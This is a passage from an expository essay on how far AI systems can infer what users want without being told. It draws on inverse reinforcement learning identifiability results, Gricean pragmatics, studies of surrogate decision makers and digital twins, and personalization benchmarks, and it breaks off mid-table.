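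Better planning helped only when the assumption fit the person. In one comparison, the researchers assumed perfect planning and replaced the network with a nearly exact planner. The share of reward rose from 87% to 98% for a person who did plan perfectly, which counts against the strong claim because a more capable method inferred more from the same evidence. For a person who was unbiased but acted with noise, the share stayed at about 9%, which shows that extra capability can be useless when the assumption is wrong.

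The people in these 2019 experiments were simulated, and the methods were crude by current standards. Shah and colleagues found that the errors from using a neural network as the planner outweighed the benefit of learning biases, and they expected better planners to reduce those errors. A better network would not remove the need for a starting assumption, because that need follows from the theorem. Of the two successful versions, one started from known rewards, which would most obviously come from people saying what they want, and the other assumed that the person is roughly rational, which requires no message from them.

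A known bias can even help an observer infer preferences. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing a path near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward was larger, so an observer would learn nothing about the rewards from her path. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger reward, but only an observer who knew she was an optimist could tell from her path which reward was larger.

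### Watching people in more situations

Amin and Singh have a more hopeful result, which separates two causes of ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in representation, like the same amount expressed in dollars or cents, and nobody needs to tell them apart. Other rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environment the observer chose. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may also value square y, but nobody can tell until the walls move. When the new layout puts x at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y.

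If the observer can build any environment, they can find the whole reward function with a short series of tests. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to identify the best and worst states. They then offer the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because many of these tests fit into one environment, doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. Amin and Singh accept that no real observer has this freedom, and they give a method for choosing the most informative environments from a limited set.

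Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. They find that the rewards consistent with her policy π are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

In this formula, f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, λ measures how random her choices are, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The function v can be anything, so the observer is missing one number for each state. Her behaviour reflects both what she enjoys now and what she expects to enjoy later, and the observer can't separate the two. Someone who puts money aside might like saving or might be looking forward to a holiday.

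An observer can separate these motives by watching two people who have the same rewards but differ in patience, or by watching them in sufficiently different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that either is enough, under a technical condition, to identify the reward up to an added constant. But to use the result, the observer would already have to know that the two people want the same things, or that one person's wants stayed the same between environments.

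Neither result solves the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because both assume a known planner. Amin and Singh assume the agent acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume the person's choices follow a known pattern of randomness. The anti-rational agent with reward −R behaves the same as the rational agent with reward R in every maze and at every level of patience, so observing them in new environments cannot tell them apart.

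A roughly correct model of how preferences produce behaviour may be enough to infer those preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any simple model of this kind will be wrong in practice. They derive exact conditions for how far a person can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. A designer could use these conditions to find which models tolerate the most error. But checking that a real person meets them would require some knowledge of how her preferences produce her behaviour, and the observer lacks that knowledge.

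### When the ambiguity does not matter

A system does not always need to know which reward is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise with two functions. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the result that the system needs, such as the best table to book. The data are sufficient if, for any two rewards,

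f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For behaviour to settle a decision, any two rewards that would produce the same data must also lead to the same decision. Reward shaping passes this test if the system only needs to find the best plan, because shaped rewards share their best plans. Changing the reward's units also passes. An assistant could therefore remain permanently uncertain about a great deal without ever making a worse booking.

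The three explanations of the diner's bookings do not pass the test. Rewards of 1 and −1 for a quiet table both fit her bookings, but the first makes the quiet table best and the second makes the lively table best. All three explanations predict the same booking, so they would pass if the assistant only had to book what she would have booked herself. The theorem therefore matters little for an assistant that repeats a person's choices on her behalf, but it does matter for one that has to improve on them, for example by deciding whether she books her usual table because she likes it or out of habit.

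### How people manage

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues point out that people can infer what someone wants even when that person's actions fail, which lets them step in and help. The researchers designed a system to do the same by treating the person as a planner with limited foresight, who thinks a few steps ahead, acts and then plans again. The system can then interpret a dead end as a sign of limited planning rather than a wish to be stuck.

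Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people's judgements about one another often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. This explains how people can infer each other's preferences even though the theorem holds. It also makes the theorem less discouraging, because a workable set of assumptions evidently exists, and a system that acquired it could use it on everyone. But people with the same assumptions would also share the same errors, so their agreement does not prove that their judgements are accurate.

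A system might also look beyond behaviour to the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. If she were a person, even a complete recording of her brain would need interpretation, because an observer would have to know what each pattern of activity meant.

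### Does the theorem support the claim?

The theorem applies to what people say as well as to what they choose, so it does not establish the weak claim, that some preferences cannot be inferred and people will always have to communicate them. Telling an assistant something is also behaviour, and Christiano's complete table of what a person would do includes her answer to every question anyone might ask. If the diner says "I want a quiet table", the anti-rational planner and the fixed habit can explain the sentence as easily as they explain the booking. Her answer helps only if the assistant assumes that people usually mean what they say, just as her bookings help only if it assumes that people usually choose what they like. The assumption about what people say may well be safer, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

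The theorem also doesn't cover the weak claim's best example. The laptop buyer's dislike of fan noise is hard to infer because she has left no trace of it, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows everything she would ever do. Her case depends on missing evidence and the information bounds, so the difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on how to interpret behaviour.

The theorem supports only one part of the strong claim, that better prediction does not by itself reveal what people want. Somebody also has to supply a judgement about what counts as a mistake, and a designer could do that once for many users without asking each of them what they want. The theorem does not show that the gap stays the same as models become more capable, because once a system has a suitable assumption about how people plan, better inference can narrow the gap without the user saying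 anything. It also does not show that only direct communication helps, since interpreting what users say also requires an assumption.

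## How much can knowledge of people in general fill in?

A customer who orders a coffee does not add that she wants it hot, in a cup and within the next few minutes, because anyone behind the counter would assume so. The main objection to the claim that alignment is a permanent problem starts from cases like this. It holds that people leave most things unsaid because they trust any competent listener to know what people usually want. On this view, a model that knew this as well as a good waiter does would rarely need a longer request.

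### From words to intentions

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from a speaker's words to what the speaker means. Much of it builds on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that conversation is usually cooperative, with each person contributing what the purpose of the exchange requires at that moment. Grice divides this principle into four groups of maxims:

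- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The same expectations apply to practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, which would be useful only later.

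If a remark would be uncooperative when taken literally, listeners look for a meaning that would make it cooperative. Grice calls this kind of unsaid meaning an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives "Could you close the door?" as an everyday example of unsaid meaning. People respond by closing the door, not by saying yes. Speakers can cancel an implicature. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) explains that "some students passed the exam" normally suggests that not all of them did, but the speaker can add without contradiction that they all passed. Listeners are therefore guessing when they infer an implicature, and even a good guess can be wrong.

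The rational speech act framework is a mathematical version of Grice's account. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one of them in mind, may use only one word ("blue", "green", "square" or "circle"), and says "blue".

A literal listener, who knows only what the words mean, would give each blue object a probability of 1/2. The speaker chooses each word in proportion to how likely this listener would be to pick the right object. If she means the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so she says each with probability 1/2. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards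 from the word to the object:

P(object | word) ∝ P(object) × P(word | object)

If all the objects were equally likely beforehand, the weights of 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She probably means the square, because if she had meant the circle, she would more likely have said "circle".

P(object) is the listener's prior, and Scontras and colleagues point out that a strong enough prior can reverse the result. If the listener knew that this speaker was twice as likely to want the blue circle as the blue square, the circle would become the better guess, with a probability of 4/7. Understanding people therefore requires knowing what they usually want as well as what words mean.

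Meaningness' *purpose of meaning* retells a story that Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores used to show how much interpretation depends on purpose. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a companion says yes. When the first person can't find it, the companion explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. In a biochemistry lab, it could be a helpful warning to someone about to store a chemical that traces of water would ruin. McCarthy (1986), a founder of AI research, particularly liked the refrigerator question and conceded that some of the examples in Winograd and Flores's book caused problems for the formal methods AI had used until then.

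Meaningness adds a version in which the companion says yes because there is lemonade, assuming that will do. The companion correctly understands that the other person wants a drink, but whether lemonade will do depends on how thirsty that person is and what they like.

Skill at inferring what a speaker means cannot settle such details on its own. A speaker may not be trying to convey all her preferences, like the diner who asks for a table, and a listener can guess the rest only by knowing what people tend to want.

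### What models have learned

Language models learn from an enormous record of people asking, answering, explaining and complaining, so they acquire much of a competent listener's sense of what people usually mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's size is an important predictor of its pragmatic skill, as are some forms of further training, although results vary widely between kinds of task. It also places models well below people, based on a 2024 study that cannot describe current models.

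More text helps too. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) used 2,250 conversational items to compare models trained on little text with one trained on three trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The models trained on little text tended to confuse different kinds of pragmatic inference, and this confusion decreased with more text. The effect of size counts only partly against the strong claim, because larger models usually learn from more text too, and the extra text is evidence.

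*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on building instructions that left out details. When the speaker meant what the context suggested, GPT filled in the details as she intended in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. None had seen examples of how to do so.

On a more optimistic view, current models already infer intended meanings reliably, and the fear of a machine that grants wishes too literally, as in the story of King Midas, is out of date. The case for this view has three parts. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that writing a goal such as happiness into computer code was hopelessly out of reach, but language models have since learned what the word means from how people use it. Another model, responding to a hypothetical child who asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, inferred that it should tell the child to ask their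 parents. Finally, OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, learned from examples of people following instructions well, and human evaluators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training.

These cases show that models can often understand what people intend, but they provide limited evidence about what people leave unsaid. The dog is an easy case for a model with a good prior, because nearly every parent who tells this story would want the same response. InstructGPT succeeded because of human examples rather than greater size, so it shows the value of evidence more than of capability. Even on the optimistic view, alignment remains unsolved. That view also depends on models often asking when they cannot tell what someone means, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested rarely asked.

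Sterken and Kirkpatrick are less optimistic in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*. People interpret one another using common ground, the background information that both sides take for granted and update as they talk. A language model instead receives the conversation as a single string of text with a maximum length. Once a conversation exceeds that limit, the model can lose track of early details, including the user's stated preferences. Even when everything fits, it may mix up separate threads or roles, such as the questions someone asks as a manager and those they ask as a parent.

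Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest that these may be fundamental limits of current designs, though they also describe remedies, each with its own drawbacks. Like the limits that Mguni and colleagues describe, these limits need not be permanent. But they weaken the comparison with a competent listener, who usually knows more than what people in general want. For example, a colleague at the next desk also knows what happened in this morning's meeting.

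### Other people's preferences

A model with a good prior learned everything it knows about what people want from somebody's words, choices or ratings. It can guess that a buyer wants a long battery life because thousands of other buyers have complained about batteries that ran out. The objection therefore refutes the claim that only direct communication with the user can narrow the gap, since strangers can have expressed the same preference. But it does not refute the statement that a system cannot learn a preference nobody has ever expressed in any form.

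People follow the maxim of Quantity and avoid telling each other what everyone already knows, so the most widely shared wishes may be among the least often stated. Hardly anyone writes that a new laptop should not smell of smoke, but a system could still learn this wish because buyers would complain if one did. A wish that almost nothing violates would leave few complaints to learn from, and a system that could act in unfamiliar ways might be the first to violate it.

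The record also represents some people better than others. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that the people who supply preference data are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and cites evidence that models describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. For a user outside the West, a more confident prior from the same record could be worse than a vaguer one. Broader data could correct this error.

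### Typical and unusual wishes

Even a prior that matched the population exactly would misread some people. In one of Gârbacea's examples, 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats. Suppose none of them say which they want, and three models have to guess:

| Model | Right for the 60% | Right for the 40% | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea which is more common, and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
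| Knows the split, and gives direct answers 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Knows the split, and always gives direct answers | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Average accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, while accuracy for the minority falls from 50% to zero. A benchmark that reported only the average would miss that decline.

However, a capable model does not need to treat everyone alike. Suppose half the users write like specialists, and 90% of these want direct answers, compared with 30% of the other users. The overall split is still 60 to 40. Without being told anything more, a model can use writing style to give direct answers to the apparent specialists and caveats to everyone else, and it will be right 80% of the time. It will still be wrong about users who want something different from most people who write like them, such as the specialist who wants caveats. Finer distinctions could shrink this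 group further, as long as people's preferences are related to something the model can observe.

Grice's maxims also partly protect people with unusual wishes. Someone who knows her wish is unusual has a reason to mention it, as a vegetarian does when booking a table at a steakhouse. Silence is therefore some evidence of a typical wish. If 20% of users have an unusual wish and three-quarters of them mention it, only about 6% of the users who say nothing have one.

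This protection depends on people knowing that their wish is unusual. The laptop buyer may think everybody hates fan noise and so not mention it. The inference from silence also makes things worse for people who forget to mention an unusual wish. In the example, a model that reasons correctly assigns a 94% probability to a silent user having the typical wish, so it has less reason to check with silent users, including the few whose wish is unusual.

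Models can also keep relying on the typical reading after feedback indicates that it does not suit the speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* included a second speaker, who meant her instructions literally, so filling in details from the context was often a mistake. When feedback suggested that such a mistake was likely, GPT still followed the context in 79% of cases and Gemini in 70%. Claude did so in 92.4%, the same rate as with the first speaker. The models did not make full use of the feedback, so better models could remove this kind of error.

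### What averaging hides

Developers often discard information about minorities when they train models. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses all their choices to build a single reward model, which scores answers during further training. Gârbacea argues that this optimises for an "average user" who may not exist, and that models should learn the preferences of individuals instead.

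Suppose a third of users want formal, brief answers without examples, another third want formal, long answers with examples, and the rest want casual, brief answers with examples. Formality, brevity and examples each appeal to two-thirds of users. A model that follows the majority on each point therefore gives formal, brief answers with examples, which none of the users want.

Averaging also hides how much people disagree. A well-fitted reward model would give two answers about the same score if annotators split evenly between them, and very different scores if they all preferred one. Gârbacea's objection that a single reward model cannot distinguish these cases is therefore too strong. But the model would also give similar scores if nobody cared which answer they got. A system could not tell from the scores alone whether people were indifferent or felt strongly on both sides, and it would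 be worth asking only if they felt strongly.

Gârbacea draws partly on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models, but it illustrates the broader point that any rule for combining conflicting preferences involves a judgement about whose preferences should count for more.

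Gârbacea argues that having hundreds of millions of users doesn't show that current models are good enough, because satisfied users have never tried a personalised model to compare them with, and high average satisfaction can hide a minority whom the models serve badly. Gârbacea accepts the objection that society needs shared standards for how AI systems behave when it comes to factual accuracy and safety, but would let models adapt their tone, format and level of detail to each user.

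This is a strong case against averaging, but a model can have a good prior without averaging. It could learn that 40% of people want caveats and take that into account, for example by offering them. But to serve a particular member of that minority without asking her or hedging, it must find out that she belongs to it. Gârbacea recommends methods that rely largely on evidence from the individual, such as past conversations, corrections, ratings and answers to questions. This supports the view that general knowledge is not enough.

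### Does a better prior reduce the residual uncertainty?

A prior can improve because a system makes better use of the evidence it has or because it receives more evidence. Suppose the true share of people with preference x is p(x), and the system's prior gives it probability q(x). If the system knows nothing else about the person, its average uncertainty is

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(X) + D(p‖q)

H(X) is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect prior. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits that errors in the prior add. Scontras and colleagues use the same quantity to measure how far a listener's beliefs are from a speaker's.

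With the 60:40 split, H(X) is 0.97 bits. A model that wrongly put the share of people who want direct answers at 20% would have a cross-entropy of 1.52 bits, and correcting its prior would remove the extra 0.55. Using writing style as well would reduce the figure further, to about 0.68 bits. Because the style was in the evidence from the start, the residual uncertainty was always 0.68 bits, and the better model only came closer to it.

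More data about other people can reduce a system's remaining uncertainty about what a user wants, but only until the system knows what people like that user want. The uncertainty left after that comes from real differences between people who have given the system the same evidence, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

How much general knowledge can narrow the gap depends on why the user has not expressed the preference. If she left it out of the request but revealed it elsewhere, general knowledge mainly helps the system interpret her records. For example, the system can recognise "$900 at most" in an email as her budget for a laptop. Access to the email makes a smaller gap possible, and general knowledge helps the system get closer to it. Without the email, the system can only estimate her budget from what other buyers spend.

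The objection largely succeeds for common preferences. If 99% of people share a wish, a model with a good prior can be left with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether a particular user shares it, without hearing from that user. A weaker model might learn less from the same record and guess wrong more often, so greater capability narrows the gap here.

When a preference is private, even a system with a perfect prior knows only how many buyers dislike fan noise, not whether this buyer does. The prior is still useful, because knowing that one buyer in ten minds the noise gives the system a reason to ask about it.

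When someone hasn't yet formed a preference, knowledge of people in general can only predict what they will choose later. If most commuters choose the lighter of two laptops after holding both, a commuter shopping for a laptop probably will too, but the prediction doesn't describe a preference she has now.

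## How well do models predict what one person wants?

A system that does not ask a person what she wants has to predict it from records of what she has said and done. Researchers have measured the accuracy of these predictions, but the figures are easy to misread because a predictor that knows nothing about a person can still be right much of the time by naming whatever most people choose.

### People predicting those close to them

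A husband or an adult daughter usually has far more evidence about someone than an assistant does, so relatives are a useful comparison. Medical researchers have tested how well they predict a patient's wishes, because somebody has to decide on treatment when the patient cannot. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when they had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

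*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of decisions involving dementia and similar conditions, gives a median accuracy of 71% for surrogates' predictions of what patients want, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. In one of its studies, with 50 pairs of patients and surrogates, surrogates who had talked about the patient's preferences predicted them better. In another, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values.

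These are unusual decisions. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that more than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, so relatives have few everyday choices to learn from. Researchers also cannot find out what incapacitated patients want, so they compare the predictions with what patients said in advance.

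Even a high score can reflect very little knowledge of the person. A separate study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients and their surrogates about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always said yes would have been right slightly more often. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was only 0.18 for the drug. Surrogates split evenly on whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, and kappa for that question was −0.02.

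These results don't set a limit on how well models can predict what a person wants. Surrogates may have seen plenty of relevant evidence and drawn the wrong conclusions from it, in which case a better reasoner could predict more accurately. But the studies do show that people who have known a patient for years are still often wrong about what the patient wants, at least for treatment near the end of life.

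### How consistently people answer

The second yardstick is how consistently people answer the same questions. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three surveys, then repeated 88 of the questions a few weeks later. A yes-or-no answer got credit only if it matched the earlier one. A numerical answer got partial credit for being close, so one that was a point away on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 83%. On average, people reproduced their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy.

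Researchers often treat this figure as a ceiling, reasoning that a model cannot predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do. It is a good rough guide, but the true limit can be higher. Suppose a diner always prefers quiet tables but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Two of her answers will agree only 82% of the time, because a mistake in either one usually makes them differ. A model that always predicted quiet tables would match her answers 90% of the time. The limit will be different again if people are inconsistent for other reasons, such as changing their minds or never having had a settled view.

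### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given a detailed record of one person and asked to answer questions as that person would. Park and colleagues built the best-known early examples in 2024 from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people, and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. According to Toubia and colleagues, the twins reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives 86% for twins that drew on both interviews and surveys.

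Toubia and colleagues built digital twins of their participants, using every answer except those to the questions the researchers planned to repeat. The twins predicted the answers to those questions with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the questions again.

Such ratios make twins look close to perfect, but they include all the accuracy a model would achieve without knowing anything about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same participants, covering 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They compared twins that had a person's full record with the same language model given less information.

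| What the predictor had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| A language model, no personal information | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| The same model and 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The same model and over 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers score as high as 63% because a close answer earns partial credit. With a person's full record, the model was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than with no personal information, and not significantly more accurate than with demographic facts alone. About 88% of the twins' advantage over random answers therefore came from the model's general knowledge of people.

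The correlation is a better test of whether a model can tell people apart. It is high when people whose twins score higher than others on a question also score higher themselves. The full record did help here, raising the correlation from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20, so it added some information about individuals. But 0.20 is weak, and corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people.

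Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it separately for each person, comparing the twin's answers with that person's own across all the questions. Suppose everyone enjoys holidays more than visits to the dentist. A model that gave each person the average rating for both would do well on this measure, even though it couldn't tell people apart. Peng and colleagues also point out that the interview data are not public, which makes it hard to check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

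*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds the same problem with personality. Its models predicted people's questionnaire scores from text those people had written, and many of the predictions stayed close to the typical score. A model that predicts this way can have a small average error even if it has learned little about any individual, and its predictions are least accurate for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

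*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures how a twin's error (its predicted answer minus the person's real answer) changes with the real answer. This can detect a model that gives everyone the same answer, because its error falls by exactly one point for each point the real answer rises. If the model predicts individuals' answers well, its error barely changes.

### Missing evidence or missed evidence?

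The twins' weak results have two possible explanations. The 500 answers may contain too little information about whether somebody would share a particular article for any model to do much better, or the model may have failed to use information that was there. A model that predicted better from the same answers would show that they contained more information, but failing to find one would not rule that out.

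General-purpose models may miss part of what such records contain. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* cites work showing that further training on observed behaviour improved predictions of what people did next. It also cites Centaur, a specialised model that is better at predicting people it has not encountered before. These findings only partly support the idea that better inference improves predictions, because the extra training also supplies new evidence about how people behave.

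Twin studies test how well a model predicts a person, which is slightly different from how well it knows what she wants. Christiano draws the same distinction. Of the 17 tasks that Toubia and colleagues held back for testing, 16 were experiments on biases and errors of judgement, and Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among the ways twins distort people. A twin scores lower when it fails to reproduce a participant's mistake, but an assistant that avoided the same mistake on her behalf might be doing what she wanted.

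### Finding a preference in a long record

Invented users make the two explanations easier to separate, because the researchers decide what the record contains. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, created 100 users with ten preferences each and wrote conversations that revealed these preferences in four ways, from direct to indirect. For the laptop buyer, the four might look like this:

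- She says that she dislikes noisy laptops.
- She mentions the same thing in the middle of a conversation about working on trains.
- She asks who decided that a laptop should sound like a hairdryer.
- She is pleased with a new laptop in one conversation, complains of headaches in another, and later says how much better she works in the library.

The researchers then asked seven models, including GPT-5, for advice to which the preference was relevant, without mentioning the preference. Another model rated each open-ended answer from 1 to 5 on whether it showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and was useful. Ratings fell when users expressed the preference less directly, most steeply for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models used preferences so little in their answers that how users expressed them hardly mattered.

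Ratings also fell when the researchers inserted unrelated conversations, which lengthened the record from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. The models clearly missed evidence they still had, since the added text took nothing away and an ideal reader would have done just as well. A one-sentence instruction to review the user's past preferences raised the GPT-5 models' ratings, though it contained no information about the user. With a record of 247,000 tokens, searching for the five most relevant past exchanges and showing them to the model again worked best.

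The models' drop in performance from directly to indirectly expressed preferences is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from weaker evidence rather than poor reading. A buyer who jokes about a hairdryer might want a silent laptop, or might only have found one machine ridiculous. The models also did worse on three further preferences per user that the conversations never expressed but a reader could infer from the others. For instance, someone who buys eco-friendly cosmetics may want eco-friendly cleaning products too.

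Guo and colleagues also found that the form of the test affects how capable the models appear. On multiple-choice questions, models scored well above the 25% expected from chance. When the researchers showed them the same options one at a time and asked whether each suited the user, most scores were closer to the 50% expected from chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the models may have been picking the odd one out. If a user dislikes noise, for example, the three wrong options are all noisy, so a model can identify the right one without her record.

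### A small model that finds more

*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better method can extract more from the same kind of record. In one example, a user picks a salad because it is the only dish that fits her dietary needs. All the other dishes contain dairy. When she later asks for an indulgent dessert, three existing memory systems choose one with dairy, while the new method avoids dairy.

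The method, called LGM, converts each past conversation into a short numerical code for the concepts it contains. When a request arrives, LGM links it to the conversations that share its concepts and combines the clues from them into a compact summary. The language model uses this summary along with the request. Combining several weak clues can reveal a preference that no single conversation shows.

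Ke and colleagues tested LGM on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark in which users reveal their preferences through behaviour and never state them. They built LGM on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| System | Accuracy, 32,000-token history | Accuracy, 128,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with standard further training | 35.6% | not reported |
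| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.7% | 44.1% |
| Best earlier memory system | 55.2% | not reported |
| LGM on Qwen3-4B | 62.9% | 51.9% |

With the shorter history, LGM beat GPT-5-mini by 14 percentage points, so the larger model made many errors about preferences that could be inferred from the record. The comparison calls for caution because Ke and colleagues took the other systems' scores from the benchmark's original publication instead of running them again, and because they trained LGM for this kind of task, whereas the GPT-5 models were not trained for it. But training cannot fully explain the lead, because the same small model scored only 35.6% after standard further training.

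The result counts against the strong claim, because a better method narrowed the gap without any new message from the user. It also shows that capability is not the same as size.

### When the record is empty

In these benchmarks, the record always contains some evidence of the preference. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) also tested cases where it contains none. The simulated assistant had 60 tools, six for each of ten kinds of task. The researchers randomly assigned each user a favourite tool for each kind of task. One request in ten named the tool to use. The rest were requests like "Order me a cappuccino", which any of six coffee-ordering tools could fulfil. The researchers ran the test with 50 users at a time, each making 500 requests, and then measured accuracy on new requests.

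| What the assistant used | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 23.9% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| The request and a log of which tools had worked | 53.4% | 57.1% | 64.8% |
| A simple count of successes, with the model stepping in only when a request named a tool | 82.5% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With the request alone, the three models did equally badly, although they differ considerably in capability. This is expected, because an assistant can get the 10% of requests that name a tool right and has a one-in-six chance with each of the others, which gives 25% in total. Greater capability didn't help because the other requests contained no evidence of which tool the person wanted. The result reproduces the two diners' problem from the information-theoretic argument with real models.

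Once the assistant had a log, capability did matter. GPT-5.2 scored 11 points more than Qwen3-30B. The logs differed because each assistant learned from the results of its own choices. But their recorded preferences were similarly accurate (67% to 71%), so GPT-5.2's lead probably came from using its log better.

Even GPT-5.2 did much worse than a program that just counted successes. Part of the program's advantage was that it began by trying every tool once, which gave it better evidence. Gan and colleagues attribute the models' poor results to having one model track statistics and interpret language at the same time. If they are right, this is a capability failure that developers can fix, in this case with a few lines of arithmetic.

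The researchers then kept the model the same and changed how much information the requests contained. Some requests described what was distinctive about the right tool without naming it, such as by asking for a travel service that compares fares by date and links to booking partners. Without any history, Qwen3-30B was right 24% of the time when no request contained a hint, 49% when a third did, 70% when two-thirds did, and 93% when they all did.

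In another version of the test, users had less consistent habits, so the same person might want different tools on different occasions. The best method then reached only 46% to 47%, whichever model it used. As with the repeated surveys, people's inconsistency limits what a predictor can achieve.

The simulation isolates missing evidence cleanly because the researchers assigned the preferences at random. A real person's choice of coffee app may well be related to her age, her phone or the way she writes, and a more capable model could use those connections. The request-only result shows what happens when nothing in the evidence bears on the preference, but not how often this is true of real users.

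### Applying a preference where it does not belong

More information about a user can also make an assistant's answers worse. In the version of the test where every request contained a hint, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 93% to 74% when the model also had the log of past successes. The requests already revealed what the user wanted, and the log distracted the model from the requests.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) study this error in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*. Suppose a user who likes jokes and emojis in her chats asks for a formal letter to her landlord about a deposit. An assistant that fills the letter with jokes has learned her preference correctly but applied it in the wrong place. Jang and colleagues consider this worse than missing a preference, because it can show unwanted or sensitive material to people the user never meant to see it.

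They first asked models only to judge whether each stored preference applied to a request. They then asked the same models to write an answer, and a separate model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the answer reflected the preferences it should have left out. The results on one benchmark were:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences it rejected when only judging | Unsuitable preferences in its answers (1 to 10, lower is better) |
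|---|---|---|
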